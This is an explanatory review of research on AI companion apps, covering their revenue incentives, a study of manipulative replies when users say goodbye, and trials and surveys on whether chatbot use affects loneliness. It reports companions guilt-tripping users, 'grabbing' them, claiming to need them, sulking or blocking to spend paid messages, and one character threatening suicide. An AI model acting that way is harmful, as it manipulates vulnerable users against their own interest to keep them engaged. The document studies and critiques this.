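Companion apps make money from advertisements, subscriptions and extras such as additional messages. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie and its domestic version Xingye, reported in a draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing that the two apps earned $18.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, with 60% from advertising and 35% from subscriptions. They had about 20 million users in an average month, so they earned less than a dollar per user over the nine months. MiniMax records advertising revenue when someone views or clicks an advertisement, so it has a reason to keep people in the app longer.

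Subscriptions create a different incentive. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, but longer conversations cost the company more in computing. The company gains when customers return and renew, even if their conversations are short. Notifications can bring customers back, and a companion's memory of past conversations gives them a reason to stay, because a rival's companion would start without that history.

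Users describe all of these features in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026). It too draws on interviews with 16 young adults who had dated a chatbot, 13 of whom shared excerpts from their chats. One woman was visiting her human boyfriend when her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person and not with it. Another said that when her companion suddenly mentioned a small detail from days earlier, she felt that he genuinely cared about her.

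Memory made little difference in the UK trial, so users may think memory created a bond that would have formed without it. However, memory may matter more over a year than over a month.

The woman whose companion remembered small details also said that her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and she had to win him back. Her app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day. An argument used them up quickly, and she then had to pay to continue.

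### What apps reply to a goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has made clear that she wants to leave, while the company may earn more if she stays. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot and about 12% on Flourish, a well-being app, so most conversations gave the app no goodbye to respond to. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

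The researchers then tested six popular apps. Their abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two researchers judged whether each reply to a goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

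| App | Manipulative replies | Showed advertisements | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. A newer abstract of the study, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), gives the figure as "over one-third".

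Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them talking. Its business model may be part of the reason, though a single app is weak evidence. Among the other five apps, advertising doesn't predict clingy farewells well. Chai showed advertisements and had published a method for training chatbots to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. The company may have changed its methods since 2023, but its result is evidence against the idea that training for engagement is enough to produce clingy farewells.

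Some of the replies also came from fictional characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character that someone has written as a jealous vampire, for example, will object when the user leaves. The company is less directly responsible for what such a character says, although it still decides which characters to show people.

### Whether these replies work

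To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. The software then told them to choose and send a goodbye message. The companion answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five lines taken from the apps. People could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these lines or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both experiments and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the six apps. Some replies used more than one tactic. The researchers didn't test a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye (3%).

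| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
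| Complaint about leaving so soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claimed neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five lines kept people talking longer than an ordinary farewell did. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) repeats the usual headline figure, that engagement rose up to 14-fold. The multiple is large because hardly anyone sends another message after an ordinary farewell. In absolute terms, the most effective line added about three messages and 80 seconds.

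Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people talking. Everyone who saw the hint and whose later messages the researchers examined was curious about what the companion had to say. The other lines made some people angry enough to answer back, though usually briefly. Many others stayed polite, and one person whom the companion had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening. Three-quarters of the people who replied to any of the five lines repeated that they were leaving.

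The hint also worked without an established relationship. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, it was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who saw the hint were more curious than those who got an ordinary farewell, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing.

These people said goodbye because the software told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who had to be somewhere. On the other hand, a real app can repeat the tactic every night. Nobody has measured whether an extra minute at bedtime grows into a longer habit or whether people learn to recognize the tactic and ignore it.

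The cruder tactics carry risks for companies. People who read the line about restraint or neglect were far more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to think someone should sue the company. The hint, which worked best, had no measurable effect of this kind. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But in his own data, readers rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, which suggests they noticed it to some extent, though it didn't put them off the app. According to the newer abstract, people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity, so noticing the tactic gives them some protection.

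### Companions that claim to need their users

Guilt explained none of the extra conversation in these experiments. De Freitas and his co-authors had partly expected this, because people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to, and 15 minutes is too short to become close to anyone. Chen and Hiniker's participants had been with their companions for one month to two years, and several did feel responsible for them.

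One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him or only used him, and he kept expressing doubt however often she swore that she did. She came to think that a companion might need company more than its user does, since it could feel "alive" only while they were talking. A man who was venting about his day told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately turned from his own problems to ask what was worrying it.

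Critics say that companions without needs can't teach people to care for anyone. Companions that claim to have needs may not fix this, because those needs never end the way a friend's do. A friend who has had a bad week recovers, and may return the favour. The woman's reassurance changed nothing, and her companion only ever needed more of her attention.

In the most disturbing case, a Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had created the character, basing it on someone with a mental illness in a book, so the company probably didn't write the threat, though it ran the model that produced it. A Replika companion put less pressure on its user. When she said she wanted to go out and meet people, it agreed that she should, but added that she would always have it.

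### What companies have documented and what critics infer

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design AI companions to retain users. They propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for features that exploit people's impulse to form and maintain relationships, so that users act in ways that benefit the product instead of themselves. Their evidence comes from the experiences of 16 users, including a few who had posted publicly about their relationships. They didn't study the companies' instructions to their models or their internal discussions, so their conclusion about the companies' motive is an inference.

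Some companies have documented part of how they keep people talking. Irvine and colleagues wrote that engagement and entertainment are the critical things to optimise in a social chatbot, and that companies often aim above all for retention. *Applied Research*, on Chai Research's website, reports that only improvements to the AI raise measures such as "monetization and engagement". *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes MiniMax's three years of optimising role-play in Talkie and studying what users do. The company noticed, for example, that people tend to ask for a new version of a reply at turning points such as a confession of love, because they want the moment to be perfect.

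None of these documents shows a company deciding to make its companions beg, sulk or pick fights. De Freitas and his co-authors say it's still unclear whether manipulative farewells come from training, developers' instructions or unplanned side effects, and whether designers know how common they are. Their results give some reason to doubt that companies tuned the farewells carefully. The most common tactic, complaining that the user is leaving so soon, was one of the least effective, and the apps used the most effective tactic less than half as often.

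A company's intention matters more for deciding how much to blame it than for deciding whether a feature is harmful. Michal Luria, who studies people's relationships with computers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that a dark pattern is any interaction that nudges users in a direction that puts the company's interest first. By that definition, a clingy farewell is a dark pattern even if it emerged by accident.

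### Warmth that users ask for

Companies can reply that their customers want warmth. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants paid $40 for a companion that claimed to be autistic, as he was, and to have had the same trouble with its family. The company profited from this invented past, but he said the companion helped his mental health and was worth the money.

People also become attached to chatbots that are not sold as companions. Six of the 16 participants had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot. One was the man whose companion, ChatGPT, expressed worry that he would stop talking to it. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many people who start using general-purpose chatbots for other tasks turn to them for emotional support within a few days, often without meaning to. In the UK survey, far more people had used general-purpose chatbots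 for company than had used companion apps.

This reply works well against the claim that companion apps create attachment through tricks, because so much attachment forms without tricks. It is a weaker defence of how chatbots in general are made, since developers also use preference training on general-purpose models. Making those models colder would probably reduce attachment, but it would also remove something people enjoy, and in De Freitas's earlier trials a caring manner relieved loneliness better than a cold one. Manipulative farewells are easier to give up, because they kept people talking without increasing their enjoyment.

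## What experiments show about loneliness and human contact

Apps that keep people talking are easier to defend if the conversations make users less lonely. De Freitas's trials show that users feel less lonely right after a conversation. To learn what happens over weeks, researchers have to assign people to use a chatbot for longer, and preferably count the people they see as well as ask how they feel.

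Four trials from 2025 and 2026, with nearly 14,000 participants in total, tested how talking to a chatbot affects loneliness. It made people lonelier in the largest trial and made no clear difference in the other three. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the trials compared different things and some were far too small to detect an effect like the one in the largest trial.

### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

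In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (typing, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked). This made nine groups of about 109 people. Everyone answered questions about their loneliness, how much they socialised with people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and their problematic use of it.

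The researchers found no significant effect of the conditions on any of these, although the conversations differed a good deal. For example, about 47% of the chatbot's typed messages showed empathy, compared with 29% of its messages in the neutral voice, but people who typed did not end the month measurably less lonely.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the beginning. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot establish whether ChatGPT caused the decline. Loneliness can also fall without a chatbot, as it did in De Freitas's week-long trial among people who only rated their loneliness once a day.

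### Heavy users within a trial

Participants could talk for as long as they liked, and they averaged just over five minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. In every condition, people who chatted for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

The widely reported link between heavy use and harm does not prove that heavy use does harm. It came from a randomised trial, but the researchers randomised the voice and the topic, while participants chose how long to use the AI.

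The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. This accounts for the possibility that initially lonelier people chat more, but not for events during the month that affect both loneliness and chatbot use. Suppose 1,000 people start out equally lonely and the chatbot has no effect on any of them. In the second week, 100 of them go through a break-up. Their loneliness rises by 4 points on the 8-to-32 scale, and they start chatting for fifteen minutes a day instead of five. At the end, the heavy users are 4 points lonelier than the light users. Adjusting for starting scores doesn't remove this difference, because everyone started with the same score.

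When people choose how much to use a chatbot, the results can just as easily make it look good. In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, people who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness, perhaps because people write more when a conversation is going well. We can't infer from either pattern how an extra ten minutes of use would affect someone.

The same problem affects some of the MIT and OpenAI trial's more detailed results. When the researchers compared the conditions among people with similar daily use, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness at average levels of use, but with less dependence. But people given a voice version chose to talk for longer than people who typed, so someone who typed for ten minutes a day was unusually keen for their group, while someone who spoke for ten minutes was closer to typical. Matching people by minutes of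 use therefore means that researchers are no longer comparing the randomly assigned groups.

In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the trial's authors, is wary of the conclusion that more use will necessarily harm people, because the researchers did not control how long people chatted and had no group without a chatbot.

### Replika against word games

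In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games on a phone or computer. Both groups completed four surveys and two recorded interviews, so they received about the same attention from the researchers. If chatbot users had improved only because they had a pleasant daily task and someone asking how they were, the word-game players should have improved too.

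The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. An 18-item scale measured social health, covering matters such as belonging to a community and enjoying activities with other people.

Among the chatbot users, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who began with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more human, crediting it with qualities such as consciousness and experience. Those who saw it as more human also reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives. The researchers think this explains how talking to a chatbot affects the way people interact with each other, and suggest that it may be a cause for concern.

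Whether it is depends on what "impact" means. Participants rated how far Replika had harmed or helped their social interactions (*a*) and their relationships with family and friends (*b*), each from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The researchers measured how far the answers were from neutral in either direction:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{|a - 4| + |b - 4|}{2}$$

Someone who answers 7 to both questions because Replika gave him the confidence to ring his brother scores 3, as does someone who answers 1 to both because she has stopped seeing her friends. The study therefore found that people who humanise a chatbot feel more affected by it, for better or worse. The researchers also did not randomise how human Replika seemed, and people are not always good judges of what has changed their friendships.

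### A chatbot against a fellow student

Comparing a chatbot with word games is fair, but few people recommend word games for loneliness. A better test is whether a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as the human company it might replace.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a trial with 296 students in their first semester, led by Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, one group chatted every day on Discord, a messaging app, with "Sam", a chatbot that listened, checked in and told them their feelings made sense. Another group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Li registered the design in advance and based Sam's manner on research into good relationships, so the trial compared the human peer with a well-designed chatbot.

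Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, they also felt less isolated at the end than the students who wrote in journals, while the chatbot users were just as lonely as the journal writers. If anything, the comparison with journals should have favored the chatbot, because writing one sentence takes far less time and attention than a conversation.

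Students did feel less bad after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which is some evidence against the idea that companions relieve loneliness because users feel heard. Li suspects that people also need the chance to give something back. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam, which fits this explanation, but the trial didn't test it directly. The human partner was also a fellow student on the same campus, and even the prospect of having lunch together could make a new student less lonely.

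After the two weeks, the students with human partners were the most likely to continue, followed by the chatbot users and then the journal writers. This result does not support the fear that a supportive chatbot will quickly replace human contact, at least among students surrounded by other students.

UBC News reports that the researchers warn against concluding that chatbots make people lonelier, since the chatbot users' loneliness did not increase. They add that first-year students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for an isolated older adult.

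### A month of personal conversations in France

The largest trial produced the most worrying result. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) studied 12,365 French adults, more than eight times as many people as in the other three trials combined. They asked half to have at least one conversation a day with an AI about their personal lives for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. People in the AI group could use any tool, such as ChatGPT or the French chatbot Le Chat, and talk as briefly as they liked about their day, feelings, goals or worries.

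After four weeks, people assigned to the conversations were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet Osmonbekov reports that they found the conversations pleasant and rated them more highly than the comparison group rated theirs.

In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) tested two pairs of opposing predictions that they had written down before the trial. Talking through worries with AI might help people feel better, or it might keep their attention on their problems. It might also give them more energy for others, or it might take the place of human company. The results fit the more pessimistic prediction in each pair.

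It is less obvious how a short chat could lead someone to miss a dinner with others. Competition for time is an unlikely explanation, because five minutes with ChatGPT doesn't fill an evening. Bloom argues that companions numb the pain that would otherwise send people out to look for company, but that doesn't fit well either, because these people reported more of that pain. Fréget guesses that the conversations sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving people a little less inclined to go out or call somebody. For example, someone who spends ten minutes each evening telling an AI about an argument with his sister may well be less keen to have dinner with her.

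#### How large the harm might be

Fréget and colleagues' abstract gives the direction of these effects and not their size, and in a trial this large the difference matters. A rough formula gives the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that a trial will detect four times out of five:

$$\text{smallest detectable effect} \approx 2.8 \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in each of two equal groups. The researchers planned to have about 4,000 people in each group at the end of the study, which gives 0.06 standard deviations, matching their own calculation. An effect that small can be statistically well established but too slight for most people to notice in themselves, although small average changes add up if millions of people make them.

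#### People who didn't do as they were asked

The researchers compared everyone they had assigned to the conversations with everyone they hadn't, including people who never opened a chatbot. This keeps the comparison random, but it dilutes the effect. To estimate what the conversations did to the people who had them because of the trial, one divides by the difference in how many people chatted:

$$\text{effect of chatting} = \frac{\text{difference between the assigned groups}}{\text{difference in the share who chatted}}$$

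As a hypothetical example, suppose 55% of the first group chatted regularly, 5% of the second did so anyway, and loneliness differed by 0.05 standard deviations. The effect of chatting would be 0.05 ÷ (0.55 − 0.05), or 0.10 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the request affected people only by getting them to chat, rather than, for example, by making them feel guilty about a daily task.

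Self-reports are the only evidence that assignment substantially raised personal use of AI. Participants kept a private tally of the days they chatted and reported the total at the end in return for a bonus. The researchers never saw the conversations. If people exaggerated, the true difference in use was smaller than reported, and the effect of each conversation was larger than it appeared.

Dropouts could be a more serious problem. Fréget and colleagues expected to lose a fifth of their participants before the second survey. If people in the chatbot group who had enjoyed the month missed the survey because they were out with friends, and this didn't happen in the other group, the chatbot group would look lonelier than it was. A pilot with 1,000 people found no sign that one group dropped out more than the other.

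For the main trial, the researchers planned to check for bias from uneven dropout with a method called Lee bounds. If 80% of the chatbot group and 84% of the comparison group return, for example, the analyst trims the surplus from the comparison group and recalculates the effect, once by removing its loneliest members and once by removing its least lonely. If both estimates are in the same direction, uneven dropout can't easily explain the result.

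#### What participants knew

People who spend a month talking to a chatbot about their feelings know they are doing so, whereas a drug trial can hide who is getting the drug. Those who think confiding in a machine is a bit sad may therefore judge their month more negatively.

The order of the questions could have made this worse. In the first survey, people answered the questions about loneliness before any about AI. In the second, the trial's *Questionnaire* put the AI questions first. Just before saying how lonely they had been, anyone who had used AI had to say how often they had turned to it for company when nobody else was available. People in the chatbot group had more reason to answer "nearly every day", which is a discouraging answer to give. Both groups got the same questions, but the reminder that they had lacked company would have affected the chatbot group more.

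This could explain some of the rise in loneliness, but it's a poor explanation for the dinners eaten alone. People may miscount how often they ate alone last week, but a question about chatbots seems unlikely to make them overcount.

The comparison group is a bigger limitation. Its members noted any personal conversations they happened to have with an AI but had no daily task of their own. People who spent the same few minutes a day writing about their feelings in a diary might have become just as gloomy. Without such a group, the experiment can't show whether part of the harm came from the daily habit of discussing one's life rather than from the AI.

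### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also take chatbots away from people who already use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The one-day group served as the comparison, which was sensible because everyone in the study had then agreed to go without AI assistants and had some experience of doing so.

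People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they went back to AI, they were still less lonely (−0.16, p = 0.02), though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the benefit grew. The benefit may have lasted because they revived some friendships.

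Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company, and 84% said they used it most often for productivity, so the trial provides little evidence about AI companions. It is still relevant to whether AI displaces human contact, because during the break some participants asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to AI. A student who can't ask ChatGPT about a problem sheet has to ask someone in the seminar, and they might end up getting coffee. Critics have mostly worried about people no longer confiding in friends, but the loss of small practical favours may matter too.

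### Why a better evening needn't mean a better month

The four trials that gave people a chatbot differ most in what they compared it with and in the smallest effect they could detect. The last column applies the formula above, assuming groups of roughly equal size. For the MIT and OpenAI trial, the figure is for a comparison between two of the three ways of communicating. Adjusting for starting scores makes trials more sensitive than these figures suggest, often by about a third.

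| Trial | People | Length | Chatbot compared with | Loneliness | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and OpenAI | 981 | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant difference | 0.2 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference | 0.4 |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | A journal, or a fellow student | Same as journal; fell only with student | 0.4 |
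| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Usual behaviour | Rose | 0.06 |

If daily conversations raise loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, the French trial would almost certainly detect it, while the smaller word-game and journal trials would usually show no difference. Their results therefore don't contradict the French trial's. They are better evidence against large effects, including the large, lasting benefits that some companies advertise.

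The French survey is harder to reconcile with De Freitas's experiments, in which a caring chatbot relieved loneliness in fifteen minutes and did so again every day for a week. Much of the conflict disappears because the studies asked about different periods. De Freitas asked people how lonely they felt just before and just after a chat, while the French survey asked about the past two weeks.

In De Freitas's week-long trial, loneliness dropped by 6 points after a chat. If the relief lasts an hour, which is a guess, it lowers the average over sixteen waking hours by 6 ÷ 16, or about 0.4 points. That is roughly 0.01 standard deviations on De Freitas's scale, too small to detect even in the French trial. The relief can therefore be real and still not show up in a monthly survey. A small loss of contact, such as one fewer dinner with a friend, would outweigh it.

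In the UBC trial, Sam improved students' mood after each chat but did not change their loneliness. Kirk and colleagues' UK trial also found a small improvement after each chat but no benefit over the month.

The results also depend on the choice of comparison. One of De Freitas's groups sat alone with their thoughts, and almost any activity would look good compared with that. The French comparison group went on with ordinary life, which for most people includes contact with others. "A stranger" meant someone on the same campus in the UBC trial and an anonymous online worker in De Freitas's.

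The type of chatbot probably explains less. Many people in the French trial presumably used an ordinary assistant, and De Freitas found that a formal, unemotional assistant reduced loneliness much less than a caring one. But Sam was designed to be caring and Replika is the best-known companion app, and neither measurably reduced loneliness over two or three weeks.

The five-month study of Replika users, however, found a lasting benefit. Its findings and the French trial's could both be right if companions help some people and harm others.

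Who took part in these trials may matter most. A trial that assigns a cross-section of adults to confide in a chatbot includes many who would never have chosen to, some of whom live with a partner. It tests what would happen if the average person took up the habit, which is the right test of Zuckerberg's case for AI friends because his case is about the average person. The evidence so far suggests that the average person would benefit more from texting a classmate than from confiding in a chatbot. But none of the four trials recruited people because they were housebound or had nobody to eat dinner with, and the case for AI companions was strongest for those people to begin with.

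## What studies of everyday users show over time

Trials assign people to use a chatbot, but surveys can cover people who chose one for themselves. In most of these surveys, people who use chatbots for company are lonelier than other people. Companions may be making them lonelier, lonely people may be more likely to want a companion, or both.

### Surveys at a single moment

*Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) compared users and non-users of "chatbot friends" such as Replika, using data from 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in autumn 2023. *Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the share of adults who used one ranged from 9% in Ireland to 18% in Italy. Users reported more psychological distress than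 non-users in all six countries and more loneliness in four. But they saw friends, relatives and colleagues face to face no less often than non-users in any of the countries.

The result on face-to-face contact is evidence against the idea that companions crowd out friends. However, the researchers grouped together everyone who used a chatbot friend, from people who rarely opened one to people who talked to one several times a day. If only the heaviest users saw fewer people, including the lighter users could have hidden that difference.

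*Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) reports on a survey of nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74. People who had personal conversations with an AI at least once a week were significantly lonelier, more isolated and more withdrawn than people who never did. Those who had them at most one to three times a month were only slightly more isolated and withdrawn. The loneliest people would probably chat most often even if chatbots had no effect on them, so this pattern is weak evidence of harm, although researchers often treat worse outcomes at higher doses as a sign of it.

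### Four surveys over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed the same adults up to four times over 12 months to try to find out whether loneliness or social use of chatbots came first. Half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, such as for companionship, regular social conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had done so.

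Repeated surveys let researchers estimate the two directions separately. In a simple version of such a model, *L* is loneliness, *C* is chatbot use, and *t* + 1 is the survey four months after survey *t*:

$$L_{t+1} = a L_t + b C_t$$

$$C_{t+1} = c C_t + d L_t$$

The numbers *a* and *c* measure how much people's loneliness and chatbot use persist over time. If *b* is positive, people who use chatbots more end up lonelier than people who started out equally lonely but used chatbots less. If *d* is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more than less lonely people who started out using them the same amount.

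Suppose two women both rate their loneliness 4 out of 10 in January, but only one of them talks to a chatbot. In May the chatbot user rates hers 5, and the other woman still rates hers 4. If the same thing happens across hundreds of similar pairs, *b* is positive. It excludes any gap that already existed in January.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated or less connected used chatbots more four months later. People who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated, but they did not become significantly less connected.

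The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. But the evidence for harm is consistent with the large French trial, where people assigned to have daily personal conversations with an AI ended up lonelier than the comparison group.

#### Why the choice of measure matters

Elizabeth Dunn thinks the two measures differ because social connection is a more stable trait. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says she wouldn't expect chatbots to "reshape our whole self-image", and that their effect shows up in feelings of isolation instead. If she is right, the single question measured a real change that the broader measure was too stable to show.

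Random error could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose that chatbots affect nobody and that everyone's underlying loneliness stays the same all year. Lonely people are slightly more likely to use chatbots, so use has a correlation (*r*) of 0.15 with answers about loneliness. People answer a single question partly according to their mood that day, so the correlation between their answers in two successive surveys (*s*) is only 0.6. Adjusting for the earlier answer then removes only part of the loneliness people started with, and chatbot use appears to predict the rest:

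$$\text{false effect} = \frac{r(1 - s)}{1 - r^2} = \frac{0.15 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.15^2} \approx 0.06$$

An analyst would conclude that each standard deviation of chatbot use raises loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations, even though chatbot use has no effect. Random errors partly cancel out on a longer questionnaire, which would raise *s*. If *s* were 0.9, the false effect would be less than 0.02, probably too small to detect even in a study of 2,000 people. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by comparing each person only with their own usual level, which removes lasting differences between people.

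#### Break-ups and other causes

Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, moves, new relationships and becoming a parent, in case such events increased both loneliness and chatbot use. People felt less connected after a break-up, but Hedrih reports that they didn't use chatbots more, so break-ups are a poor explanation for the results. A spell of depression would be a better one, because it can build up over months without any event that a survey would ask about.

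Fewer than half of the participants (979) completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn also call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions from them.

### Companionship on Character.AI

Most people in Folk and Dunn's study didn't use chatbots socially. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied committed users in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Their sample was 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Participants rated six statements on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging, and the researchers averaged the answers into a well-being score from 1 to 7.

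Only 12% said that companionship was their main reason for using the app. Their well-being was 0.48 lower than that of equally intensive users with other main reasons. (The paper describes its figures as standardised, but this one makes sense only as points on the 7-point scale.) Of those with other main reasons, 47% still described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". When the researchers classed everyone who used such words as companionship users, the gap was 0.32. Among the 237 people who donated their chats, those with a larger share of companionship conversations had lower well-being.

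All three ways of identifying companionship gave the same answer, which is reassuring. But all three used data from a single period, and the researchers acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

#### Heavy use and confiding

The paper reports that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who used the app intensively. This sounds as if the heaviest companionship users felt worst, but the regression shows something different. Among people with other motives, each standard deviation of intensity went with well-being 0.30 points higher. For companionship users, the model lowers this slope by 0.31:

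$$0.30 - 0.31 = -0.01$$

Heavy companionship users were about as happy as light ones. The gap widened because, among people with other motives, heavy users were happier than light users. The app may not be the reason they were happier. The intensity scale includes the item "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", and contented people may be more likely to agree with it.

Confiding shows a clearer pattern. Among companionship users, each standard-deviation increase in willingness to confide in chatbots was associated with well-being about 0.30 points lower (0.08 − 0.38). One reason may be that people who already feel terrible have more distress to disclose. In the donated chats, conversations with a lot of disclosure often concerned emotional distress (61%) or suicidal thoughts (18%). The results for intensity and confiding also depend on the 130 or so people who chose companionship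 as their main reason for using chatbots. Neither result was statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots.

#### People with few close contacts

The gap in well-being between people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship and other users was about the same whatever the size of their social networks. A model in which the gap didn't vary with network size fitted the data about 6.5 times better than one in which it did. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and people with small networks had lower well-being in general. The paper's figures don't support the claim in Stanford HAI's article about this research that intense use was linked to poor well-being among people with small networks, most strongly when they wanted companionship.

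For intense use in general, the pattern was the opposite of the one in the article. Use that was one standard deviation more intense went with well-being that was 0.36 points higher among people with small networks (one standard deviation below average), but only 0.14 points higher among those with large networks (one standard deviation above). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The result fits equally well with the more hopeful idea that chatbots help people with few friends the most.

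### The same users a year later

Zhang and several of the same researchers also ran the year-long study of Character.AI users, in which 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. They wanted to test whether companions displace time with other people. At the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues asked how much time per day people had spent with others in person over the past week. They then estimated a path with two links, from engagement with the chatbot to time with people, and from time with people to well-being:

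$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

The −0.17 means that people who were one standard deviation more engaged with the chatbot spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. The 0.14 means that people who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between chatbots and well-being that displacement could explain. This part is statistically distinguishable from zero but very small, and would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 down about one place. The results were similar for companionship use and confiding.

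Even this small figure may not reflect displacement, because all three measurements come from the same follow-up survey. The researchers didn't ask about in-person time at the start, so they can't show that it fell for anyone. Suppose a man becomes depressed in spring and stops seeing his friends. By summer he is spending two hours every evening with a character on the app. In this analysis he looks like a case of displacement, even though he stopped seeing his friends first.

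The measurements taken a year earlier give better evidence of whether engagement or lower well-being came first. Engagement at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the model accounted for well-being at the start and engagement at the follow-up. But people who were more engaged at the start tended to stay engaged, and people who were engaged at the follow-up felt slightly worse at that time. This indirect link was only about −0.02 to −0.03, and one of its two steps relies on measurements taken at the same time.

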